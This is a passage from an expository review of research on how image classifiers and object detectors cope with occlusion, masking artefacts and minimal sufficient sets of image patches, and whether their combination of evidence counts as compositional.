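The networks of the time could not recognise people's minimal images, even after training on such pieces, and their accuracy declined gradually where human accuracy dropped sharply. The gradual decline is partly expected, because a network that hardly recognises a piece has little accuracy left to lose. The comparison indicates that people extracted more from these small pieces than the networks could. But it could not rule out sudden failures in networks, because the researchers had chosen the pieces by testing people.

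### Networks that fail after a one-pixel shift

Srivastava and colleagues therefore searched for pieces on which networks fail suddenly. They tested VGG-16, Inception and ResNet, three convolutional networks that were then among the best, on 500 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures in 1,000 classes. They cut out every possible square region of each photograph at several sizes, enlarged it to the size the network required, and checked whether the correct class was among the network's top five answers. Then they compared each region with versions shifted by one pixel or shrunk by two. They counted a region as fragile if the change made a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. The two kinds of flip were about equally common.

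ResNet had the most fragile regions. When the squares were 80% as wide as the photograph's shorter side, ResNet's classification of nearly 2% of them changed between right and wrong for at least one way of shrinking them. At 20% of the shorter side, this rose to nearly 8%. Regions for which every way of shrinking changed the result are the closest equivalent of human minimal images, and they made up about 0.4% of regions at the smaller size.

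These changes to the picture are very small. In a photograph 375 pixels high, the smaller squares are 75 pixels wide, so a one-pixel shift replaces about 1.3% of what is visible, compared with about 0.3% for the larger squares.

The network's scores often changed too much for near-ties between classes to explain all the flips. In a sample of 40 fragile regions, the network's confidence in the correct class differed by an average of 56 percentage points between the two versions. Even if a drop of that size runs from 78% to 22%, where softmax is most sensitive, the odds on the correct class fall about twelvefold, from roughly 3.5 to 1 in favour to 3.5 to 1 against.

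Another possible explanation is that convolutional networks are sensitive to an object's exact position. Srivastava and colleagues tested this with a small network and the CIFAR-10 collection of 32-pixel-wide pictures. They used pooling, which keeps a feature's largest value within an area and discards where it occurred. Pooling over the whole image should make a network nearly insensitive to position. When they moved a 12-pixel picture around a black background, one-pixel moves changed the label 75% of the time with small pooling areas and 10% of the time with the largest. But when they shifted a 12-pixel window across a larger picture, about 65% of the windows remained fragile even with the largest pooling area. Shifting the window adds pixels on one side and removes them on the other, and pooling does not compensate for that.

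Adding small crops to the training images and using standard techniques against overfitting each reduced the number of fragile regions, but many remained. The networks tested are old, so the exact rates may not apply to current recognisers.

### Objects that change the labels of other objects

An occluder can also affect the recognition of objects it does not cover. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos showed this in *The Elephant in the Room* (2018) with object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find and give each box a label and a score. The researchers cut an elephant out of one photograph and pasted it at various positions in a picture of a living room. In some positions a leading detector missed the elephant, and in one it labelled the elephant a chair. The detector also stopped finding a cup and a book elsewhere in the room, and changed a chair's label to couch.

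To measure how common this was, they moved pasted objects across 29 images in steps of five pixels. At each position they matched the detector's boxes with those it had drawn before the pasting, pairing only boxes with the same label. They then calculated

S = (total overlap of the matched boxes) / max(number of new boxes − 1, number of original boxes).

The overlap of a pair ranges from 0 to 1, and the subtraction accounts for a box around the pasted object. If nothing else has changed, S is 1. A position counted as affected if S fell below a chosen threshold.

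| Positions included | Affected at S < 0.3 | Affected at S < 0.5 | Affected at S < 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All positions | 10.3% | 20.6% | 53.7% |
| Pasted object covers at most 20% of any original object | 3.1% | 6.7% | 22.6% |
| Pasted object covers no original object | 2.4% | 4.5% | 9.0% |

Most of the disturbance therefore occurs when something is covered. The last row is still surprising because the detections changed substantially at about one position in 22, even though every original object remained fully visible.

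Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest several explanations. Detectors usually discard a box that overlaps a higher-scoring one, so covering one object can restore a discarded box and start a chain of changes. This chain, as they describe it, begins with a covered object, so it does not easily account for the last row. Another possible cause is that the pasted object has unnaturally sharp edges. A third is that the features a detector uses to label one box can depend on pixels well outside it.

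They illustrate the last point with a partly visible cat that the detector YOLOv3 labelled a zebra. They changed only the pixels around the cat, not the cat itself. Blanking everything outside the cat's bounding box left the label unchanged. When they also blanked the background pixels inside the box, the label became "cat". Adding random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog".

The detector also changed its labels when the researchers copied an object to another place in the same photograph, so unfamiliar pairings such as elephants and cups cannot be the whole explanation either.

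Grounding DINO, a more recent detector that searches a picture for whatever a written phrase describes, is also sensitive to where an added object stands. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) used an image generator to add objects to photographs of roads, and found that whether the detector missed an object depended more on the object's location than on its type. Even when the added objects were all robots, placed at random on the road, the misses clustered in particular regions. This is consistent with the elephant going undetected in some parts of the living room, but the study did not test whether an added object changes the labels of other objects.

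### Half the image removed

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, removed far more of the picture. They divided each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images into 196 patches and blacked out a random selection. With half the patches gone, the convolutional network ResNet50 classified 0.1% of the images correctly, while DeiT-S, a vision transformer with about the same number of adjustable weights, classified 70% correctly. The accuracy of a larger transformer, DeiT-B, fell only from 81.7% to 75.5% with half the patches gone, and was still 37% with nine tenths of the image gone.

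DeiT-B's internal vectors changed more than its accuracy suggests. With half the patches missing, the correlation between the final vectors for the intact and masked images was 0.77 for DeiT-B and 0.13 for ResNet50. So a transformer can often give an image the same label even when its more detailed representation of the image changes noticeably.

A vision transformer divides images into patches, which might have given it an unfair advantage. Naseer and colleagues therefore shifted the masks out of line with the transformer's grid, tried other patch sizes, and blacked out single pixels. The transformers remained ahead, although the largest one lost much of its accuracy when the masks were shifted. Their lead narrowed considerably with a coarse four-by-four grid, probably because a few large squares can hide the whole object. Small scattered patches usually leave some of every part visible.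 The 70% figure therefore reflects tolerance of gaps more than an ability to recognise a dog without its head.

Training also affects how well a network handles occlusion. *MixPro* (2023) presents a way of altering training images for transformers, and DeiT-S trained with it did better than the ordinary DeiT-S at every level of occlusion. The advantage that Naseer and colleagues found may therefore come partly from the heavy image alteration that is standard in training the DeiT family, as well as from attention.

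### Failures that come from the mask

Blacking out patches of an image removes what they showed, but it also adds black squares with sharp edges, and ordinary photographs rarely contain dozens of these. The network's score may fall because of this unfamiliar pattern rather than the missing parts, in which case the experiment reveals little about how the network combines parts.

ResNet50's score of 0.1% looks suspicious because, with 1,000 equally common classes, a network that gave the same answer for every picture would score the same. DeiT-S scored 70%, which shows that the remaining patches contained plenty of evidence about the object.

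Another experiment by Naseer and colleagues adds to the suspicion. They shrank each picture to 128 by 128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a black square of 224 by 224 pixels. DeiT-S was right 62.9% of the time and ResNet50 about 5.4%. The smaller size may have contributed to ResNet50's failure, but the whole object was still visible.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, investigated the problem directly, using 10,000 ImageNet pictures. A convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels, so for ResNet-50 they filled the removed patches with black. A transformer's attention layers accept any number of patches, so for the transformer ViT-S they could leave the removed patches out and keep the original position codes for the rest. They trained both networks with the same basic alterations to the images, so differences in those alterations can't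 explain any difference between the networks.

When half the patches were missing, ResNet-50's answers were concentrated in a few classes, including "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle", which a photograph covered in black squares slightly resembles. ViT-S's answers remained spread across the classes. ResNet-50 also changed its answers quickly when the researchers removed the least important patches first. Once a quarter of the image was gone, its new answers were mostly unrelated to the original object, while ViT-S's tended to be related.

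Filling the patches with the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each picture or randomly coloured pixels gave similar results and did not solve the problem. Blurring reduced the bias, but blurred patches still show roughly what was there. The choice of colour also affects conclusions about which parts of a picture matter. When Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight mask colours, the regions it ranked as most important barely agreed more across colours than random selections would.

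As a control, Jain and colleagues made the masks familiar by retraining both networks on images with half the patches removed, following an earlier proposal known as "remove and retrain". The retrained ResNet-50 kept its original answers much more often as patches disappeared, while retraining changed ViT-S little. Many of the ordinary ResNet's failures therefore came from its inexperience with masks rather than a lack of visible evidence.

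Retraining is a limited control because it produces a different network, which may rely on different parts of the picture. It can show that the visible patches are enough to recognise the object, but not that the original network would have recognised it from them if the mask had been neutral.

A network that learns to cope with one kind of patch may not cope as well with another. King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026), in *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, trained a small ResNet from scratch and tested it on pictures partly covered by a patch in a colour taken from the picture itself. It was right 61.6% of the time when trained without patches, 62.3% when trained with black patches, and 65.7% when trained with patches in the pictures' own colours.

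Transformers are not immune to misleading masks. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly labelled "tumor". The label changed to "healthy" after they blacked out irrelevant areas, though the tumour was still visible. To measure the general tendency, they compare how often the network gives each label before and after masking. If pᵢ is the share of intact images that receive label i, and qᵢ the share of masked images that do, the bias is

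Σᵢ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ).

The bias is 0 if masking doesn't change the share of scans given each label. If a network labels half the intact scans "healthy" but 90% of the masked ones, the bias is about 0.37. Some shift towards "healthy" would be reasonable if the masks often hid the tumour, but the shift persisted when the researchers avoided covering the central patches, where a tumour was most likely to be.

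They corrected the bias without changing the network. Their method replaces the raw class scores z with Wz + b, choosing W and b so that masked images receive the labels the network gave to the intact versions. On one set of medical images, this reduced the bias from 0.170 to about 0.009. Modifying the transformer to ignore the covered patches, much as Jain and colleagues had done, reduced it only to 0.150.

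A low bias does not guarantee that individual answers are right, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Sridhar and colleagues also report that the correction did not reduce accuracy. Together these results suggest that much of the evidence still reached the raw scores, and that the mask mainly distorted the comparison between classes.

The mask objection weakens some of the earlier findings much more than others. ResNet50's drop to 0.1% accuracy is poor evidence about how that network combines parts. The evidence that DeiT-S tolerates occlusion is stronger, because it stayed accurate even though an unfamiliar mask would normally lower its accuracy. The effects that Rosenfeld and colleagues found far from the pasted objects are real changes in the detectors' output, but the pasted edges may have contributed to them.

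The objection largely doesn't apply to the fragile regions found by Srivastava and colleagues, because they cropped the photographs instead of covering parts of them. Enlarging the crops might have introduced a different distortion, but the results were the same for crops that were already the right size, and a version that added black borders instead of enlarging the crops supported the same conclusions.

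### Coloured and textured occluders

Covering the same region with different things can also separate the effect of the missing part from the effect of the mask. Any difference in accuracy must then come from the occluder. King and colleagues used 80 ImageNet photographs, each showing one object in focus. They drew identical lines across each picture in black, in a colour taken from the object, or in a colour taken from the surrounding scene.

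The older convolutional networks did worst with black lines, as the mask objection predicts, and best with scene-coloured ones, whether the lines were horizontal, vertical or diagonal. Two transformers, ViT and MaxViT, had slightly more trouble with the scene-coloured lines, while a third, Swin, resembled the convolutional networks.

The shape of the mask also seems to matter. ResNet101, a larger relative of ResNet50, correctly classified 18 of the 80 pictures under all the conditions, and ViT classified 71. The lines had an occlusion factor of 0.5, apparently meaning that they covered half of each picture. ResNet101's 22.5% is poor, but it is far above the 0.1% that ResNet50 scored with half the patches blacked out. The comparison is rough because King and colleagues chose pictures with a clear central object.

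In *OASIC*, Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026) used occluders more like those in outdoor scenes. They adapted DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on a very large collection of images, to distinguish 196 types of car. They then covered irregular areas of the test pictures with either plain grey or foliage, smoke or rubble cut from real photographs. None of these occluders appeared in the car images used for training. Foliage and rubble reduced the network's accuracy much more than grey did, and the effect of smoke was in between.

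For this network, plain masks therefore underestimate the harm done by foliage or rubble. Maps of the regions that most influenced its output suggest why. Under grey masks, these regions stayed mostly on the visible parts of the car, but under foliage and rubble they often moved to the occluder.

Gijzen and colleagues used this finding to improve recognition. Their system finds areas that don't resemble unobstructed cars, paints them grey, estimates how much of the image they cover, and passes the result to a version of the network trained for about that much occlusion. Averaged over levels of occlusion, it scored 23.7 points higher than a network trained only on clear pictures and 18.5 points higher than one trained on pictures with foliage. Both the grey paint and the choice of network contributed to the gain, which supports the view that occlusion harms recognition both by hiding evidence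 and by adding misleading patterns. No single version of the network was best at every level of occlusion.

These newer studies still add occluders artificially, and none tests the large multimodal models that now do much image recognition. Within those limits, they suggest that modern transformers handle plain gaps well but remain vulnerable to strongly textured occluders.

### Where people and networks fail

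People and networks can both fail abruptly, but mostly on different pieces of a picture. Srivastava and colleagues showed people 40 fragile regions. One group of 20 saw the version that the network recognised, and another group saw the slightly altered version. Human accuracy differed by 14.5 percentage points between the two versions, while the network's confidence differed by 56 points. This contrast is somewhat exaggerated because the researchers selected the regions for the network's failures. The accuracy of a group of people is also a different quantity from one network's confidence. Even so, most people who could recognise one version could evidently recognise the other.

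The researchers also compared the two kinds of failure on six of Ullman and colleagues' photographs. People had an average of 5.3 minimal images per photograph, and the network had 13.4. Part of that difference may come from the search, which tried every region for the network but followed only selected branches for people. The locations of the minimal images are more informative than the counts. Human minimal images tended to centre on meaningful parts, such as an eagle's head or wing, while the network's often consisted mostly of background. On every photograph, the overlap between the two sets was less than 6% of the total area they covered.

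Human and network failures also depend on different properties of the occluder. In King and colleagues' study, 165 participants saw a picture for 150 milliseconds, with or without lines covering it, then an unobstructed picture, and said whether both showed the same kind of object. They were right 93.0% of the time when nothing was covered, 87.4% with black lines, 87.1% with object-coloured lines and 85.5% with scene-coloured lines. The older convolutional networks handled scene-coloured lines best. Among the three occluders, only the difference between black and scene-coloured lines was statistically reliable, so the evidence that camouflage harms people's recognition more than black lines do is modest. The participants' percentages can't be compared directly with the networks' accuracy, because people chose between two answers and the networks chose among 1,000.

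A sudden failure is compatible with composition. In the earlier example of a feature that requires both a wheel and a window, covering the wheel switches the feature off entirely, even though the rule that combines them is regular. Many human minimal images could work this way. For example, every remaining piece of the eagle's head might be necessary for recognition.

The network's fragile regions are harder to explain in terms of such parts. A one-pixel strip of background can determine whether ResNet recognises an eagle, even though no beak or wing has appeared or disappeared. If the network follows a regular rule, that rule must combine something other than the parts people would name. Srivastava and colleagues compared the features inside VGG-16 for pairs of nearly identical crops. The features looked the same in the first layers but clearly different in the last ones, so the small difference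 at the edge of the picture had grown as it passed through the network.

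## How networks combine evidence from visible patches

When a recogniser suddenly fails as more of a picture is hidden, a small region has made a large difference to its output. But several quite different rules for combining that region with the rest of the picture can produce the same failure. To tell the rules apart, researchers have to test many combinations of visible patches, rather than just hiding more and more of the picture.

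### Three rules for combining patches

Suppose four patches of a photograph show parts of a car. A recogniser could combine them by conjunction, detecting a car only when all four are visible. It could use a graded sum, in which each visible patch adds a little to the score for "car". Or it could combine them by disjunction, so that any of several smaller sets is enough, such as patches 1 and 2 or patches 3 and 4.

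For the sum, let each visible patch add 2 to the raw score for "car", while the only rival class stays at 5 whatever is visible. With n patches visible, softmax gives

p(car) = exp(2n) / (exp(2n) + exp(5)).

The probability of "car" is 0.95 with all four patches visible, 0.73 with three and 0.27 with two. Hiding a second patch therefore changes the label, although it lowers the raw score by exactly as much as hiding the first.

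| Patches visible | Conjunction of all four | Graded sum: probability of "car" | Disjunction: 1 and 2, or 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | car | 0.95 | car |
| 3 | not car | 0.73 | car |
| 2 | not car | 0.27 | car for 2 of the 6 possible pairs |
| 1 | not car | 0.05 | not car |

Average accuracy under random masking can't show which rule a network follows on a particular picture. Under the disjunction, hiding one patch always leaves a sufficient pair intact, hiding two at random does so a third of the time, and hiding three never does. Over many pictures, average accuracy would therefore fall from 100% to 33% to 0%, which looks fairly gradual even though the recogniser fails abruptly on every picture.

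### The argument from sudden failure

Composition does not require recognition to fade gradually as a recogniser's parts disappear. Recognisers often fail suddenly, but this does not show that their parts do not compose.

All three rules in the table are compositional in the sense used in semantics, because each determines the answer from what each patch contributes and which patches are visible. Conjunction fails most abruptly of the three, and it is also the rule that gives "red balloon" its meaning. A green balloon meets one of the two conditions, but it does not partly count as a red balloon.

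The graded sum fails suddenly for a different reason, which is that softmax is steepest where two classes have equal scores, and this is also where the label changes. *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch* (2020) reports an experiment in which a network classified smaller and smaller pieces of 5,000 pictures. For most pictures, the network's confidence in the correct class fell by more than 0.5 in a single step. In 3,418 of them, the largest fall came just as the piece became too small for the network to classify correctly. A sum would produce this pattern as well as a conjunction would, because with two classes, confidence falls from 0.75 to 0.25 if the difference between the raw scores changes by only 2.2.

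Gradual failure does not prove composition either. Even if a patch contributed something different in every picture, with no regularity, the recogniser would still lose confidence gradually as long as no single patch mattered much.

Better evidence against composition would be a case where the recogniser's output for the whole changes while its outputs for the parts, and their arrangement, stay the same. Researchers can use the substitution test to look for such cases. They can also test one rule at a time, such as the plain sum. In the car example, the log-odds of "car", ln(p / (1 − p)), are 3 with four patches, 1 with three and −1 with two, so each patch adds 2 regardless of what else is visible. If hiding a patch lowered the log-odds by 2 in some combinations and not at all in others, the plain sum would be wrong. Four patches allow 16 combinations, and the sum has only five numbers to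 fit (one for each patch and one for the rival), which leaves 11 results to check it against.

Even if the evidence from separate patches does not simply add up, it could still combine by conjunction, disjunction or many other rules. A collapse on one picture is therefore not a strong case against composition, because it doesn't show that every reasonably simple rule fails, or that what researchers learn about the parts in some pictures doesn't help them predict the results in others.

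### Minimal sufficient explanations

An experimenter can try all the combinations of four patches, but a 7 by 7 grid has 2⁴⁹ of them, or about 560 trillion. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, therefore looked for small sets of patches that are enough by themselves. If f(N) is the probability of the network's chosen class when only the patches in N are visible, and f(x) is its probability for the full image, then N is a minimal sufficient explanation when

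f(N) ≥ 0.9 f(x),

and no smaller set within N meets this condition. "Minimal" means that every patch in the set is necessary to it. Another sufficient set elsewhere in the picture may have fewer patches.

These sets come from a beam search, which starts from a few patches that a heatmap marks as important, adds one patch at a time, and keeps only the highest-scoring sets at each step. This makes the problem manageable, but it can miss conjunctions. If two patches matter only together, neither raises the score alone, so the search will probably drop both.

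For 80% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the convolutional network VGG needed 10 or fewer of the 49 patches to stay within the 90% limit. Many images also had more than one sufficient set, so Shitole and colleagues describe the network's decisions as disjunctions of conjunctions. For example, a network might recognise a goldfinch either from its head and wing together or from its wing and tail.

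It's less clear how common this is. Shitole and colleagues report an average of 1.87 explanations per image when no two may share a patch, but they also report that 79% of images had only one and 15% had two. Those percentages suggest an average closer to 1.2. If two explanations may share one patch, the reported average rises to about 4.5.

Shitole and colleagues also developed structured attention graphs to display the results. Each graph starts from several minimal sufficient explanations. Arrows lead from each one to the sets of patches that remain after deleting a patch, and the graph shows the network's confidence for every set. In a user study, 100 participants saw two partly hidden versions of a picture and chose the one they thought the network would score higher. According to *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), the graphs raised average accuracy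 from 57% to 86%, while ordinary heatmaps made no significant difference. The task used pictures with several explanations, which favours the graphs.

### Graded and disjunctive networks

In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2024) used minimal sufficient explanations to compare different kinds of network. They divided each of the first 5,000 images in ImageNet's validation set into a 7 by 7 grid and replaced hidden patches with a heavily blurred version of the picture. Their beam search kept five sets of patches at each step. They then deleted patches from each explanation one by one and counted its sub-explanations, the smaller sets that still kept at least 50% of the full image's probability. They repeated the count with thresholds of 60%, 70% and 80%.

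In the car example, all four patches together give a probability of 0.95, so a sufficient set must reach about 0.86. Under the graded sum, only the full set does. Its four sub-explanations are the sets of three patches, each of which keeps 77% of the original probability. The conjunction also has one explanation with four patches, but no sub-explanations. The disjunction has two explanations with two patches each and no sub-explanations. Many sub-explanations therefore suggest graded combination, while several small explanations with few sub-explanations suggest disjunctive combination.

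| Network | Explanations per image | Patches per explanation | Sub-explanations at the 50% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (convolutional) | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C2 (the same design with newer training) | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T (convolutional, with design ideas from transformers) | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
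| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

Jiang and colleagues call the networks with many sub-explanations "compositional" and the others more "disjunctive". This differs from the usage in semantics, where a conjunction is perfectly compositional. By their measure, a network that followed strict conjunctions would not be compositional at all, because it would have no sub-explanations. The table compares how graded the networks are, but it provides little evidence about whether the content of the whole depends systematically on the contents of the parts.

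The counts also exaggerate differences between networks because larger explanations contain many more subsets. A set of 8 patches has 254 smaller non-empty subsets, while a set of 12 has 4,094, so a few pictures with large explanations can raise the average a lot. Size probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, though. ConvNeXt-T and ResNet50-C2 have similar numbers of explanations of similar average size, but ConvNeXt-T has more than nine times as many sub-explanations.

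ConvNeXt-T combines evidence in a graded way even though it is a convolutional network, so attention is not necessary for graded combination. Attention does not guarantee it either. Distillation trains one network to imitate the outputs of another. When the transformer DeiT-S was distilled from a convolutional network, its sub-explanations fell from 2,408 to 468. It also had more explanations than the ordinary version, with fewer patches in each. Distillation apparently transferred some of the convolutional network's way of combining evidence as well as its outputs.

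To find out what made ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T so graded, Jiang and colleagues changed their designs one step at a time. Reducing the area over which each layer combines information lowered the counts by about 40%, to 3,090 for ConvNeXt-T and 4,276 for Swin-T. Changing the normalisation, which rescales features inside a network to keep them in a manageable range, had a larger effect. The original designs use layer normalisation, which rescales the features of a single image relative to one another. Batch normalisation, common in convolutional networks, rescales each feature separately, using its average and spread over a batch of training images.

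Batch normalisation reduced the counts further, to 673 for the modified ConvNeXt-T and 943 for the modified Swin-T. Group normalisation, which rescales groups of features together, raised them above 7,000 in both networks. Accuracy on ImageNet changed by little more than one percentage point throughout, so networks with similar accuracy can combine evidence very differently.

Jiang and colleagues found that a few features reached much higher values than the rest under batch normalisation. If those features dominate the decision, losing a patch that activates one of them would seriously weaken recognition. But normalisation doesn't fully determine how a network combines evidence, because distillation also made a transformer with layer normalisation less graded. The researchers suggest that graded networks might be better at expressing partial confidence, while disjunctive ones might give steadier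 answers when objects are partly hidden, but they say they don't have enough evidence to decide which is better.

An appendix in the longer version of *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms* tests how robust these results are. Training several of the networks from three random starting points preserved the main contrast, with an average of 6,349 sub-explanations for Swin-T and 214 for a modern ResNet50. Changing the mask had a much larger effect. Replacing blur with plain grey reduced the count from 5,360 to 769 for ConvNeXt-T and from 7,268 to 1,374 for Swin-T, but only from 297 to 234 for ResNet50. Swin-T therefore had about 6 times as many sub-explanations as ResNet50 with grey, compared with about 24 times as many with blur.

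Jiang and colleagues attribute the decline to misleading grey patches, but the blur may also have left some evidence visible. Transformers trained without distillation remained more graded than ResNet50 under both masks, though the size of the difference depended heavily on the mask.

### Sets that preserve the label

A set of patches can meet the 90% criterion for a class even when the network ranks another class first. If a network gives "car" a probability of 0.3 on the full picture, the patches need to reach only 0.27, and another class may well score higher. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, object that such a set does not necessarily reproduce the network's decision, and that a low enough threshold would make any set of patches sufficient.

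Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, measured how often this happens. When they ran Shitole and colleagues' method on ResNet50 with ImageNet pictures and the usual 90% threshold, 94% of the explanations had the correct top label. With the threshold close to zero, only 2% did. The objection therefore barely affects the explanations that Jiang and colleagues counted. It is more serious for their sub-explanations, because a set of patches that keeps only half the original probability may have lost the label.

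Chockler and colleagues also complain that the method can find thousands of explanations for one image. Jiang and colleagues report averages of about 7 to 13 explanations. The thousands are sub-explanations, which by definition fall short of the 90% criterion.

ReX, a tool developed by researchers at King's College London and elsewhere, selects pixels based on the label the network gives them. In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2026), Chockler, Kelly and colleagues define an explanation as a minimal set of pixels that receives the same top label as the full picture when everything else is masked. The set can have any shape, so it does not depend on where grid lines fall.

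Computing such a set exactly would take far too long, so ReX first estimates how much each region is responsible for the label. Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021), in *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers*, define the degree of responsibility as

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other regions that one has to mask before masking this one changes the label. A region that changes the label by itself has a responsibility of 1. If a network can recognise the earlier fire engine from either its ladder or its flashing light, each of the two has a responsibility of 1/2, so neither looks irrelevant. (The "compositional" in the 2021 title refers to yet another thing, the way the method builds its explanation from progressively smaller regions.)

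ReX divides the picture into four random rectangles, masks them in different combinations and calculates each one's responsibility. It subdivides the responsible rectangles and repeats the process until they contain fewer than 10 pixels. By default it does this from 20 random starting divisions and averages the results. Finally, it reveals pixels on a masked background in order of responsibility until the network gives the original label again.

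According to ReX, ResNet50 needed only the rear tyre to classify one picture of a bus with a person standing in front of it as "bus". A second explanation contained the front tyre and a very small piece of the rear tyre, and the researchers think the front tyre alone would not have been enough. On that reading, ResNet50 combined the parts of this bus partly by disjunction and partly by conjunction.

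Responsibility alone does not identify the rule. In the car example, each patch has a responsibility of 1 under the conjunction, but 1/2 under both the graded sum and the disjunction. Under the sum, hiding one patch makes each remaining patch essential to the label. Under the disjunction, hiding patch 3 or 4 makes patches 1 and 2 essential.

### When many sets are sufficient

Chockler and colleagues extended ReX to look for several explanations in one picture. They applied the new tool, MULTEX, to ResNet50 and 3,923 ImageNet pictures. About 48% of the pictures had at least two explanations that shared no pixels, preserved the label and kept at least 90% of the original confidence. Without the confidence requirement, more than 90% did. Shitole and colleagues' method, under the same confidence requirement, found at least two such explanations in about 30% of the pictures, perhaps because its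 fixed grid makes each explanation include unnecessary pixels.

A sum can produce several separate explanations for one image, as a disjunction can. Chockler and colleagues prove that the largest possible number of minimal sufficient sets among n pixels is the number of ways of choosing half of them. Their example that reaches this limit is a recogniser that checks whether at least half the pixels are green. In an entirely green picture, any half of the pixels is sufficient and none of them can be dropped, so a picture of 10 pixels has 252 such sets. This recogniser just counts and applies a threshold, so a large number of minimal sets does not show that a network has learned many separate ways of recognising an object.

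Mixing patches from different sets can distinguish these cases. Suppose patches 1 and 2 are enough for "car", and so are patches 3 and 4. Patches 1 and 3 together should fail if the recogniser has learned those two particular combinations, but succeed if it only needs enough evidence from anywhere. None of the counts of separate explanations includes this check.

The comparison between networks also depends on what researchers count. Jiang and colleagues group ConvNeXt with the transformers, while Chockler and colleagues report that ConvNeXt resembles ResNet50 and that both differ markedly from a vision transformer. The two teams tested different versions of these networks, and their results may not conflict. Jiang and colleagues' ConvNeXt-T also resembles the newer convolutional networks in the number and size of its explanations. It differs from them only when the team counts what remains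 of each explanation after deleting patches, which Chockler and colleagues' method, MULTEX, does not do.

A sufficient set can lie entirely outside the object. In a picture that ResNet50 labels "racket", MULTEX found two explanations containing parts of the tennis racket and a third containing part of the player's shorts. The network's confidence in the label was slightly higher for the shorts (0.25) than for either piece of the racket (about 0.23).

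### How much of an image different networks need

Kelly and colleagues used ReX to compare 15 networks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. For the 500 pictures with known labels, one large version of ConvNeXt needed an average of 5.0% of the image to reproduce its own answer, and EVA Giant, a transformer with about a billion weights, needed 5.4%. Three large ResNets needed 13% to 14%, three other vision transformers 10% to 16%, and three Inception networks 23% to 25%. After adjusting for differences between the networks, they needed about 2.6 percentage points more of the image when they misclassified it.

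These figures do not give a fixed ranking of designs. In the 2026 study by Chockler and colleagues, ResNet50 needed 3.3% of the average ImageNet picture, much less than larger related networks had needed. ConvNeXt-Large needed 2.9% and a vision transformer 16.9%. The networks differed in training and size, both of which probably matter.

The number of pixels a network needs may also depend on the mask. ReX replaces hidden pixels with a constant value, so a network that copes well with such masks can recognise an object from fewer pixels. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the set seems to indicate how robust a network is to these unnatural images. They also suggest that very small sets could be a sign of overfitting, meaning that a network has learned details of its training pictures that do not hold more generally. Set size alone is not enough to distinguish between these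 explanations.

Different networks also rely on different pixels. Kelly and colleagues measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which for two sets A and B is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the total size of the two sets:

D = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|).

The overlap score is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. The average score between the best networks of the five designs ranged from 0.14 to 0.30. The lowest value, for EVA Giant and an Inception network, is partly due to their sets differing in size. A set covering 5.4% of a picture and another covering 23% cannot score above about 0.38, even if one contains the other. But EVA Giant and ConvNeXt scored only 0.29, even though they need similar amounts of the picture.

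People generally can't recognise objects from such sparse evidence. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) compared people with convolutional networks on pictures from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. People named the correct class 19.2% of the time when they saw only 5% of the pixels, and roughly 94% of the time when they saw the full picture. Guessing would give 10%. The networks classified the same sparse pictures very accurately. The pixels that are sufficient for a network may therefore contain nothing a person would recognise as a wheel, a wing or any other part.

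### When adding more of the picture lowers the score

A few pixels can be enough for a network to label an image, while much of the rest of the image raises or lowers its confidence in that label. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, distinguish sufficient pixels, which produce the label by themselves, from necessary ones, whose removal changes it. They call a set complete if it is both. Across three networks and three image datasets, ReX, the tool they used to find these sets, needed an average of about 4% of the image to reproduce the label, but about 53% to find a complete set that also matched the original confidence. Requiring a match to four decimal places inflates the second figure, but the gap is still large.

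Kelly and Chockler also show that adding more of the original picture can change a correct label to a wrong one. ResNet50 labelled a small set of pixels "ladybug", as it did the full picture. When they added 10 or 20 more pixels (the paper gives both numbers), the label became "eft", a young newt. This conflicts with describing the network as a simple disjunction of conjunctions, because under that rule a sufficient set remains sufficient whatever else becomes visible. The change can be explained if the network sums the evidence for each class and the classes compete. The added pixels may support "eft" more than "ladybug", and the rest of the picture may then add enough support for "ladybug" to restore that label.

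Another of their examples is harder to explain as a sum. ResNet50 labelled a picture "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6, and gave a complete set of its pixels the same label with a confidence of about 0.76. Adding more pixels brought the confidence back down to 0.6, although ResNet50 also labelled them "washbasin" on their own. If the network added up raw scores, and an empty picture favoured no class, pixels that support "washbasin" over every other class should have raised the confidence.

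The two sets of pixels therefore seem to interact, unless the masks themselves affected the scores. A combination whose parts interact can still be compositional, as in "large mouse", where the size meant by "large" depends on "mouse".

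## Whether the arrangement of parts matters

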